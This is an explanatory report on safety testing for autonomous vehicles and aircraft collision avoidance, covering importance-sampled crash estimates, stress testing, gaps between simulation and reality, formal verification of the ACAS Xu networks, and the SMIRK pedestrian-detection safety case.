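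The researchers compared the two kinds of training on a simpler task, in which the network controlled the eight nearest cars and earned 20 points for every crash it caused. The network learned to cause crashes with the dense version, which discarded 80.5% of the runs entirely and 99.3% of all steps, but made no progress with ordinary training on the full data. Feng and colleagues also proved that discarding uncritical steps leaves the average training adjustment unchanged and never makes it noisier. They estimate that it removes about 99.3% of the noise in this case, but the estimate depends on an assumption that they defend only for early training.

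A network that learns only from crashes it generated itself can make the crash estimate look steadier by avoiding crashes that are hard to evaluate. When the researchers trained a network this way, tests with the resulting traffic underestimated the crash rate. A low estimate can therefore come from badly trained traffic as well as from a safe car. The researchers solved the problem by collecting all the training data under a fixed rule, with the threatening car making its hostile move 1% of the time.

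### The experiments and the claimed speed-up

Feng and colleagues claim their method is 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic. The table gives the number of runs needed for an estimate within 30%.

| Test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
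| German roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The real car was a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two test tracks in Michigan. The other cars were virtual. A simulator moved them and sent their positions to the Lincoln by radio, and the Lincoln steered and braked to avoid them.

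The speed-up is measured against simulated natural traffic, not public roads, and excludes the computation for training, which used 500 processor cores. The 100,000-fold figure comes only from the track tests, for which the researchers simplified their traffic models. With the full models, they expected to need around 10,000 laps, too many for an academic group. The speed-up for detailed traffic is therefore closer to 1,000-fold or 2,000-fold, which is still enough to make an impractical test routine.

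Driving 25 million laps to check the track result was not feasible. For the simple highway, the researchers simulated 234 million runs in natural traffic, and the results agreed with the trained traffic's. At the natural crash rate, those runs contained only about 37 crashes, enough to confirm the overall rate to within about a quarter but too few to learn much about each type of crash.

The track results also imply a suspiciously low crash rate. Thirty crashes in 25 million laps of a 4 km track is one crash in about two million miles, whereas the paper gives one in about 530,000 miles for the average American driver. Open-source research software is unlikely to be four times safer than a person. The estimate is for a car that received the position of every other vehicle by radio, in simplified traffic, so quoting it as a crash rate for real roads would be a mistake.

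### Three other ways to choose tests

#### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. Researchers first used it on an aircraft collision avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to a car approaching a crosswalk. A learning program controls how the pedestrian moves and what errors the car's sensors make. It loses points for every improbable choice, and far more if the run ends without a collision. The car's driving software ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road, and the search found collisions that resulted from this.

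*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In the scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck while the search adds errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. In 2,000 runs with random errors, the truck never hit the car. After 1,000 training runs, the search produced a collision in 94.6% of 300 further runs.

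The search chose errors that would cause crashes, and nobody reweighted the results to correct for this, so that percentage is not a crash rate. The search also kept finding variations on one pattern. The same team then trained a generative model to produce varied failures. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but the errors involved were much more likely to occur. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the car, so those collisions provide little evidence about the planner. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, had already noted that stress testing tends to find similar failures repeatedly and to find unavoidable crashes. They reduced both problems by building knowledge of driving into the reward.

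#### Situation coverage

Situation coverage is the share of possible combinations of circumstances that a set of tests includes. It is meant to expose gaps in the specification as well as in the software. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) gives the example of overtaking an unusually wide vehicle. If nobody wrote a requirement or any code for this, engineers won't find the omission by checking the requirements or measuring code coverage. They might find it by listing situations. Similarly, a list of the places where people cross roads might have prompted Uber's engineers to consider pedestrians outside crosswalks.

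Hawkins and Alexander tested the idea on a simple simulated car that had to find a target on a road map. They sorted maps by three distances, such as the distance from the car's start to its target, and divided each distance into six levels, giving 216 possible situations. In the same computing time, tests guided by coverage reached about 80% of the situations and random tests reached 36%. The extra coverage made little difference to fault detection. Both methods found all seven planted faults, and the average map exposed 5.05 faults with guidance and 4.50 without.

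This was a weak trial of the method, because the car had an accident in about a third of runs even with no planted faults, and the planted ones were easy to find. The authors expect coverage to help more with mature software, where the remaining faults need an unusual combination of circumstances. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't show it. The result also depends on which circumstances the tester lists, and three distances on a map describe a street poorly.

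#### Agents with goals

Another approach gives the simulated road users goals. In *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2019) placed pedestrians beside a straight road and counted a test as useful if one of them stepped out in front of the car while it could still avoid a collision. With three pedestrians moving at random, 42.7% of tests were useful. When the pedestrians walked along the pavement and crossed as the car came near, the figure was 85.5%. A more elaborate version, in which the pedestrians chose the nearest one to cross alone, looked more realistic, but only 71.7% of its tests were useful.

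The car in this experiment drove straight at a constant speed and never braked. The study therefore measured how often the agents created an opportunity to find a fault, and found no faults. The agents' advantage also shrank as the researchers added pedestrians, because when people move at random on a crowded street, one of them will usually end up in front of the car.

Of these methods, only weighted sampling like Feng and colleagues' produces a crash rate that engineers could cite in a safety case. Stress testing finds specific failures for them to fix, which may be more useful during development. Situation coverage records which situations they have tried, and agents produce more encounters for the same computing time.

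### Whether the simulation matches the road

Importance sampling cannot correct a mistake in the natural traffic model. If one real driver in 2,000 cuts in sharply, but the model uses one in 10,000, the true crash rate in the earlier example is five times the estimate, and running more simulations will not reveal the error. Feng and colleagues call their estimate "unbiased" in the sense that, on average, it matches the crash rate in their own simulated natural traffic.

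They built that traffic from large sets of driving data recorded by two University of Michigan programmes. Such recordings contain few examples of the rare, violent manoeuvres that matter most to the estimate. They also show how people drive around other human drivers. People may behave differently around a car with nobody in it, for instance by pushing in more often if they learn that it always gives way. A model fitted to these recordings would miss that change.

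Engineers check a simulator by running the same scenario in simulation and on a track, then comparing the sensor readings, the vehicle's response to identical commands, its path and whether it crashed. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) did this with a small model car on indoor tracks in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They tested one system that detects obstacles with lidar and plans a path around them, and an end-to-end system that steers from camera images. The table shows how many runs ended with the car colliding or leaving the lane.

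| | Real test | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects added to real sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar system, difficult track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, difficult track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

The simulator missed every failure of the lidar system and reported failures of the camera system that never happened in reality. On an easier track, both systems passed every test in every setting, so a developer who had compared results only on that track would have concluded that the simulator was accurate.

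The researchers then gave the lidar system's planner the true positions of the obstacles, and the real car completed all eight runs, so its earlier failures had come from perception. Feng and colleagues also sent true positions to their Lincoln, so their track tests could not have caught perception failures. The simulation also had errors in how the car moved. The simulated car turned left in a circle 45% tighter than the real one but matched it much more closely on right turns, perhaps because its makers had calibrated it on right turns.

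This result comes from only eight runs of a model car in a laboratory, so it may not apply to robotaxis. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026), a study of small drones, also found that simulated faults carry over only in part. Four of the six faults found in simulation recurred in field tests. The two that did not concerned the drone's flight boundary and its emergency behaviour.

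Most studies of the gap between simulation and reality don't measure the safety outcomes that a safety case needs. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies and found that 107 compared sensor data or perception results, while only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions. A realistic camera image is useful, but it doesn't show that the car will crash in the same places in simulation as on the road. Engineers can use recorded road data to check whether perception gives the right answers, but they can't use it to validate the closed loop, in which the car's actions change what it sees next, because a recording stays the same when the car brakes.

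A manufacturer therefore has to validate its simulator for each use. Stopping distances measured on a test track may justify using the simulator to test emergency braking on a dry road, but not to test how a camera sees a pedestrian at dusk. UN and EU approval rules also set requirements for simulation evidence.

### Which tests to repeat after an update

After an update, a developer with enough computing power can rerun every simulated scenario it has. Test-track time and detailed sensor simulation are scarcer, so the developer has to choose which scenarios to run with them. After retraining, it can't limit that choice to scenarios that test the parts of the software that changed.

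The list should include every scenario that an earlier version failed. Engineers should run each one several times, because some simulators give different results for the same test and a single pass may be luck. The list should also include near misses. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a tool that finds near misses in crash-free simulations and alters them slightly. Many of the altered scenarios ended in failure, so an old scenario that the car barely passed is a good place to look for a new fault.

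The retest list needs some easy scenarios as well as the hardest version of each. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that existing autopilots generally can't be assumed to pass a less critical test because they passed a more critical one. For example, a car that stops for a pedestrian at 20 metres might fail to stop for one at 40. Keeping only the hardest versions would save time but could miss such failures.

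A list of old scenarios cannot contain a failure that the update has just introduced, so developers also need to search for new failures. Reusing a search tuned to the old version can give badly wrong results, even with correct weights. Suppose an update completely fixes the problem in the cut-in example, but the new version crashes in one out of ten cases when the car ahead brakes hard. In natural traffic, the car ahead brakes hard in one overtaking out of 100,000, so the crash rate is still one in a million.

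The tester reuses the old test traffic, in which half of the overtaking cars cut in sharply and the other half behave naturally. In 10,000 runs, hard braking will probably never happen, and there is a 99.5% chance that the tester sees no crashes and concludes that the update worked. In the remaining 0.5% of cases, the tester sees one crash, with a weight of 2, and estimates a crash rate 200 times too high. Almost every individual result is wrong, although the method is still unbiased because the average over all possible results is exactly one in a million.

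Feng and colleagues ran a second vehicle model in traffic trained for the first, without retraining the traffic, and still got an accurate estimate about 1,000 times faster than in natural traffic. This suggests that the trained traffic contains dangers common to different vehicles. But one successful transfer is little evidence that the same traffic would work for an update with an entirely new weakness.

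Retraining the traffic against each new release is safer, but it takes more computation. Developers can also search directly for differences between releases. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes a version of stress testing that looks for events in which one system fails and another doesn't. The work concerned aircraft collision avoidance, but a carmaker could use the same approach to look for crashes that only the new release has.

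A simpler precaution is to give every known type of danger a minimum share of the test traffic. If the car ahead had braked hard in one of every ten runs, the tester in the example would have seen about 100 crashes in 10,000 runs and caught the new fault at once. A situation list can supply the types of danger to include, but it will miss any that nobody thought to list.

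## ACAS Xu: proofs about a neural network that avoids collisions

Each simulated test tries only one situation, so testing can miss a fault that occurs in situations nobody tried. For a small neural network, a computer can sometimes prove that a requirement holds for every input in a given range. One of the most popular subjects for such proofs is an experimental controller for ACAS Xu, a system that steers unmanned aircraft away from collisions.

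Once a second, ACAS Xu uses seven inputs to advise the drone that carries it on how to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. The inputs are the distance between the two aircraft, the intruder's direction and heading relative to the drone, the two speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the last advisory. ACAS Xu then issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak turn of 1.5 degrees per second to the left or right, or a strong turn of 3 degrees per second to the left or right.

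The designers calculated a score for each advisory in advance and stored the scores in a table, where the lowest score marks the best advisory. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for existing aircraft electronics. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) replaced the table with neural networks trained to approximate the scores. Splitting the table among many small networks made the networks as fast as a table lookup. The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the other five inputs and has 300 neurons, and all 45 together need less than 3 megabytes. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes a way to shrink the table without neural networks.

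### Turning a requirement into regions

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten requirements for these networks in numerical form. The third says that if an intruder is close, directly ahead and flying towards the drone, the network must not issue "clear of conflict". It covers this region of inputs:

- The aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart.
- The intruder is within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead.
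- Its heading is within 2.4 degrees of the opposite of the drone's.
- The drone is flying at 668 mph or more, and the intruder at 655 mph or more.

The forbidden outputs are all sets of five scores in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. The requirement holds if no point in the input region produces a forbidden output.

Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the total through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

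$$\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0,\; x)$$

A neuron is on when its total is positive and passes through unchanged, and off when its total is negative and becomes zero. Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to a linear formula, which a computer can easily check over a range of inputs.

Katz and colleagues give an example with two neurons, which together compute

$$y = \max(0,\; x) + \max(0,\; -x)$$

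Suppose *x* is a car's distance in metres from the middle of its lane, negative on the left and positive on the right. The requirement is that *y* must stay below 1.5 whenever *x* is between −1 and 1. Each neuron alone can output anything from 0 to 1, so a quick estimate of the highest possible sum is 2, which is too high to prove the requirement. Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer.

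| First neuron | Second neuron | Possible inputs | Output | Highest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 0 to 1 | *x* | 1 |
| off | on | −1 to 0 | −*x* | 1 |
| on | on | only 0 | 0 | 0 |
| off | off | only 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output never exceeds 1, so the requirement holds for every input in the range. If the limit were 0.5 instead of 1.5, the first case would contain a counterexample, such as *x* = 0.8.

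Two neurons give four cases, but 300 neurons give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one.

### How Reluplex searches the cases

Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, looks for a counterexample while splitting as few neurons as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve sets of linear inequalities. For each neuron, it stores the total going in and the value coming out, and it temporarily allows the two to be inconsistent. Suppose it has to find an input between 0 and 1 that makes the two-neuron network output at least 0.5.

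1. Every number starts at zero. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output is the sum of the two neurons' values, so Reluplex sets the first neuron's value to 0.5.
3. The first neuron's total is still 0, which doesn't match its value, so Reluplex raises the total to 0.5.
4. That total equals the input, so the input must also be 0.5. The second neuron's total is then −0.5 and its value is 0, as it should be. Everything agrees, and the search ends.

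This search needed no splits. If Reluplex has to repair the same neuron five times, it splits the search into two cases, trying the neuron first as on and then as off. Each split narrows the values that other neurons can take, so splitting about a tenth of them was often enough to settle the rest. On eight simple questions, with a limit of four hours each, the best general-purpose solver answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

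If Reluplex finds an input that breaks the requirement, engineers can run the network on it and see the failure. If it rules out every case, it has proved the requirement. If it runs out of time, the requirement is neither proved nor disproved. Because Reluplex rounds numbers as it calculates, its proofs could be wrong. It checks that the accumulated error stays small, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct result.

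| Requirement | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores below a set limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | proved for 1, broken by 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved | 7.8 hours |
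| 4. Slower intruder close ahead, flying the same way: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder at least 12,000 feet away and not ahead: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | no answer | |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | broken | 11 hours |
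| 9. Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder at least 36,000 feet away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

The 35 failures of requirement 2 were due to a problem with the requirement. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after advising a turn they can score "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. The researchers considered this acceptable. The failure of requirement 8 was a real fault, in which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

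### From one decision to a whole flight

All ten requirements concern a single decision, so the network can satisfy them and the drone can still collide. For example, two aircraft in the region for requirement 3 are closing at more than 1,300 mph and are less than a second from meeting. If they are at the same altitude, the network's advisory comes too late to help, because even a strong turn moves the drone only about 20 feet sideways in that time.

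In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed whole encounters in closed loop, so that each advisory affected the ones after it. They generously assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and a drone that follows every advisory instantly. They counted a collision whenever the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude.

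Their method works backwards from the collision. They rounded positions, speeds and angles to a grid before passing them to the networks, which left a finite number of possible inputs. They then divided all possible collisions into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and ran the networks to see whether they would have issued the advisory that led to the collision. They repeated this step, going back one second at a time. If they find no earlier position where the networks would have issued that advisory, that group of collisions cannot happen. If they can go back to a point where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, the collision is possible.

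The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the encounters on the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one case, an intruder flying at 759 mph came into range of a drone flying at 96 mph. The networks advised a turn immediately, but the drone was too slow to get out of the way. A longer detection range might prevent this kind of collision.

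Another case is more worrying, because the system caused the collision. A 750 mph intruder was coming up behind a drone that was already clear of its path. Starting from the published positions, the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if the drone had flown straight. Instead, the networks advised right turns for most of the next minute, which turned the drone nearly 90 degrees and brought it within 254 feet of the intruder. None of the ten requirements applies to any moment of that flight.

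In a third case, the intruder flew at only 266 mph and the encounter lasted 159 seconds. As the intruder passed directly behind the drone, its measured angle jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, although it had hardly moved. At the same moment, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran suspect that the jump led to the collision.

Random simulation would probably have missed some of these cases. In batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the researchers found an average of 17 collisions between aircraft at the same altitude. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and were converging, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. Simulation studies also tend to compare the total number of near-collisions with and without the system, and that total can fall even if the system causes some collisions.

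The method can also prove safety. With the drone's speed limited to between 682 and 818 mph, it took about 32 minutes to rule out a collision in all 3.7 million cases it had to check. The proof applies only to the version with rounded inputs, so a developer relying on it would have to fly that version.

These results don't show that ACAS Xu itself is unsafe, since the networks were an early prototype and many of the collisions involved a very slow drone and a very fast intruder. But a real drone would also have to handle imperfect sensors and intruders that turn.

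### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers, the programs that search for these proofs, in a yearly competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three verifiers solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. Many of the problems took only a few seconds. The set includes the problems on which Reluplex ran out of time.

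The networks in the competition had from a few hundred to 138 million parameters. The table shows how the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, did on some of the problem sets.

| Network | What has to hold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | the ten requirements | 186 of 186 solved |
| Image classifier with 138 million parameters | same label after small changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 proved |
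| Cut-down object detector | still finds the object after small changes to the image | 66 of 72 proved |
| Two small vision transformers, about 70,000 parameters each | same label after tiny changes to every pixel | 123 of 200 proved |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers | same label after small changes to every pixel | none of 45 proved, 36 broken |

Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, which also depends on the network's structure and on how much the input can vary. The winner proved every problem for the largest network but only 123 of 200 for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. No program proved any of the traffic-sign problems, which looks bad for road vehicles. Other sign classifiers may do better, though, because the ones tested are an unusual type with most weights restricted to +1 or −1.

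Most of the image problems test only whether a label stays the same when the pixels change slightly. This is useful, but far from proving that a car detects every pedestrian. That proof would need a definition of a pedestrian, which nobody has. Other problem sets test other properties, such as whether a controller keeps a simple machine stable, or whether a network's output always rises when a particular input does.

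Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems in the transformer set, far more than the winner. Its designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so the set would rarely expose a false proof. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems. The second-placed program, Vibecheck, gave no wrong answers, although its two developers had built it in two months with an AI coding tool. The organisers eventually want every verifier to produce a proof that other software can check. Until then, a safety case that relies on a verifier also needs evidence that the verifier is correct.

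Some new vehicle software uses foundation models, large general-purpose models that can interpret images and language. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) consider direct proofs about these models very difficult. They recommend proving properties of the surrounding components whose correct behavior engineers can specify exactly, and monitoring the system as it runs. They also argue that a proof about a model is useful in practice only when engineers connect it to a requirement on the whole system, which was the missing step for the ACAS Xu networks.

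### Proofs about camera images

ACAS Xu is convenient to verify because each network has only five inputs, all with known limits. A camera image has far more inputs, and no one can specify exactly which images are valid inputs. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), by Sydney Katz and colleagues, concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. Two numbers describe the aircraft's situation, its distance from the centre line and its angle to it, but the network receives 128 pixels. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that the researchers had shrunk colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16.

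A verifier could in principle consider every combination of 128 grey values. Almost all of them would be noise, and a failure on noise is irrelevant to taxiing. The requirement should cover only real runway views, but no formula distinguishes them from other images.

The researchers therefore trained a second network to generate runway images from the aircraft's two numbers and two more for other variation in the scene. They connected this generator to the controller to form one network with four inputs, each with clear limits, which standard verifiers can handle. In the 2026 competition, nine programs solved all 60 problems based on the taxiing network.

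The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator can't produce images of a wet runway in low sun, the proof doesn't cover those conditions, and nothing in the proof would reveal the gap. The researchers also replaced their original generator with a smaller network that imitates it, to make verification easier, so any errors in the imitation affect the proof.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes a way to check the generator. The controller's perception network estimates the aircraft's position from generated images and from real images not used to train the generator, and the researchers compare the estimates. This can reveal a poor generator, but it tests only a sample of images and has the same limits as comparing a traffic simulator with the road. The paper applies the same check to emergency braking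 with a front-facing camera, a verification problem it describes as still open.

### Proofs after retraining

A proof applies to one exact set of weights. If developers retrain the network that broke requirement 8, all earlier proofs about it no longer apply, even if the weights change only slightly. Five of the ten requirements apply to that network, and a current verifier could recheck them in less than ten minutes, at 116 seconds each. Proofs about single decisions by the other 44 networks remain valid because their weights haven't changed.

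Closed-loop results are harder to preserve after a network is retrained. The retrained network operates only when the aircraft are about 100 seconds from losing vertical separation, so results for aircraft already at the same altitude would still hold. An encounter that begins with more vertical separation may involve the retrained network and then several others, so engineers would have to analyse it again.

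Even so, proofs are much easier to redo after an update than evidence from driving. The requirements stay the same, and a computer can check the updated network against them in minutes or hours, whereas a fleet may need weeks or years to drive its miles again.

The method in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) can shorten the work further by reusing the tree of case splits from the old proof. For the updated network, the verifier starts from a modified version of that tree and favours the splits that worked well before, so it spends less time looking for useful ones. It still checks every case with the new weights, so an error in the old proof doesn't carry over. The old and new networks must have the same architecture. The method probably helps less after extensive retraining, because a neuron that was worth splitting in the old network may always be on in the new one.

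*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes another method, which reuses earlier findings that certain combinations of on and off neurons are impossible. It is designed for checking different questions about the same network, so it suits engineers who add a requirement without changing the model. It doesn't help after retraining, because new weights can make those combinations possible.

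Developers who retrain only the taxiing aircraft's controller can keep the image generator and rerun the proof. If they move the camera or add an airport, they also need to retrain the generator and compare its images with real ones again. If the controller kept learning in service, the proof would become invalid every time the weights changed, possibly while the aircraft was moving.

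## SMIRK: a complete safety case for a learned pedestrian detector

Nobody can yet prove that a camera system will recognise every pedestrian, so developers have to rely on weaker evidence, such as test results and records of how they chose the training data. A safety case explains how that evidence is meant to show that the system is safe. Complete public examples are rare, but Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published one in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* and released the software and 185 gigabytes of images with it.

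SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that Swedish companies and researchers built for a driving simulator. When its radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the object resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject impossible cases, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can. The human driver does everything else.

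The operational design domain is a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and a top speed of 70 km/h. At most one pedestrian is present, upright and either standing still or moving in a straight line at constant speed. Even for this simple domain, the safety case has 34 parts, including documents, data sets and test results.

### One hazard, followed through six stages

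The team used AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a six-stage method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Each stage produces evidence and a written argument about what that evidence shows. The team applied the stages to the hazard that SMIRK fails to brake for a pedestrian, as follows.

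1. Scoping: engineers decide which vehicle requirements depend on the learned component. SMIRK must brake if, and only if, the car is about to hit a pedestrian. The team rated a missed pedestrian as very severe, but noted that the driver can still brake.
2. Requirements: they turn this into targets for the network. It must find 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres, roughly the distance the car covers in four seconds at top speed, and miss no more than 7% within 50 metres. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive frames, it may miss the pedestrian at most once.
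3. Data: they specify what the images must contain. SMIRK's had to cover every type of pedestrian in the operational design domain, at distances from 10 to 100 metres. The team scripted 4,928 simulated scenes with pedestrians.
4. Learning: developers train the network, record their decisions and test it on images they kept out of training.
5. Verification: people who did not develop the network test it on a further set of images.
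6. Deployment: engineers put the network into the complete system and test that.

The second hazard is "ghost braking", where the car brakes for something that is not a pedestrian. The driver has almost no chance of preventing this, so the team limited false detections within 80 metres to one per thousand images.

A weakness of the third stage is that the detector's training images include no children or road workers. The team used eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue but trained the detector on only three, two men and a woman in ordinary clothes. The verification images show a businesswoman, a boy and a male road worker. The test is more demanding because the detector had never seen those figures, but the images cover every type of pedestrian only if the test images are counted.

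### The test results

The table shows the results on the 208,884 verification images, with and without the check for unfamiliar inputs.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
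| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produces twice as many false detections as the limit allows. The check solves that problem but creates another, shown in the last row. The written requirement allows 1% of sequences to fail, and SMIRK exceeds that. The testers instead compared the result with a limit of 3% and concluded that SMIRK met every requirement. Borg and colleagues don't explain the difference.

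The first row understates the detector's performance because the percentages include images with no pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would score only 96.3%. In images showing a pedestrian within 80 metres, the detector found the pedestrian 99.9% of the time without the check and 98.0% with it.

The misses also come in clusters. If they were independent from frame to frame, only about 0.4% of sequences would contain two or more, but the measured figure is six times that. As with errors in lane detection, an average over single images does not show this clustering.

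To test the complete system, the team picked 25 scenes with pedestrians out of 2,430 possible combinations, so that every pair of conditions, such as a child and a slow car, occurred at least once. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, it slowed the car from 11 metres per second to 3.1 before impact.

In the last case, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hit her at 15.99 metres per second. Hard braking in the roughly one second before impact should have slowed the car by several metres per second. The paper reports that SMIRK braked but doesn't explain why the car barely slowed. Both collisions still count as passes because the test only required SMIRK to start braking.

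### How the argument fits together

AMLAS provides a template for each stage's argument, drawn as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. A claim at the top splits into narrower claims until each is small enough for a piece of evidence to support it. The diagram also records the context and assumptions on which the claims depend. In words, the verification branch of SMIRK's argument looks like this:

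- Claim: the detector meets its safety requirements.
  - Argument: testing is a suitable way to show this, because methods of formal proof are less mature for a network this complex.
    - Claim: the testers were independent of the developers. Evidence: a log showing that engineers from a different company led the tests.
    - Claim: the detector meets the requirements on the verification images. Evidence: the results in the table above.
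    - Claim: those images are good enough to test what the requirements are meant to achieve. Evidence: the log's account of how the team chose the tests.
    - Claim: the test platform is representative of the one on which the detector will run. Evidence: the same log.

The whole argument depends on the hazard analysis having identified the right requirements. If the analysis missed a hazard, the car could be dangerous even if every claim based on those requirements were true.

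The argument also needs all four of the lowest claims. The second is false if the limit is 1%. The third relies on images of three people on one kind of road. The fourth is easy to support for SMIRK, which runs only in the simulator, but it would be among the hardest for a real car, as the tests comparing a model car with its simulation showed.

### The check for unfamiliar inputs

SMIRK's second network is an autoencoder, which learns to compress an image and then rebuild it. It takes the part of the picture that the detector has marked as a pedestrian, reduces it to 1,024 numbers and tries to reconstruct the original. Because it has practised on the training images, it should rebuild similar images well and strange ones badly. The check measures the average squared difference between the original pixel values *x* and the rebuilt ones *x′*:

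$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

If *E* is above 0.004, SMIRK rejects the object and does not brake. The team set this threshold using part of the development data that included some cylinders, choosing a value that would reject about as many images as there were cylinders.

The check rejected every cube and pyramid in the verification images. These shapes are crude stand-ins for the animals and traffic cones that might cause ghost braking on a real road, and the result is only weak evidence of how the check would handle an object shaped more like a person. At close range the check could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians, so the team switched it off within 10 metres. The final version analyses only the marked object. An earlier version analysed the whole picture and showed promise in detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not pick out the shapes.

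The check only examines objects that the detector has already identified as pedestrians, so it can prevent braking but never trigger it. If it rejects a real pedestrian, it makes the first hazard worse. Once the check rejects an object, SMIRK permanently treats that object as unfamiliar, so a mistake in one frame can disable emergency braking for that pedestrian.

Within 80 metres, the check removed 307 false detections and added 2,762 missed pedestrians. All the added misses were within 50 metres, and 2,546 were images of the road worker, the only adult man in the verification set. Without the check, the detector missed him in 54 images. The most likely explanation is that he looked different from the three figures in the training data. The paper lists partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the check's trouble at close range as known errors, but it doesn't mention the road worker,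 even though road workers are among the people most likely to be standing in a road.

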